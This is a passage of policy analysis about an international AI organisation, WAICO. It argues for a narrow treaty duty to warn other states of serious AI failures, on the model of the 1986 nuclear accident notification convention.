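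Light duties suit some of WAICO's purposes better than others. Members benefit from training and shared software, so a legal duty to take part adds little. Goodwill is least reliable for managing risk. A government that discovers a dangerous fault in a widely used model has reasons to stay silent, such as protecting a national company or concealing its own mistake, while a warning would mostly benefit other countries.

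The drafters could have required members to warn each other about serious AI failures without copying the Council of Europe. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The convention did not tell states how to run their reactors, and it needed only three ratifications to take effect. China, Russia and the United States all joined. A similar duty for AI would be just as narrow, and a country with few engineers could meet it by passing on what its hospitals or banks had reported.
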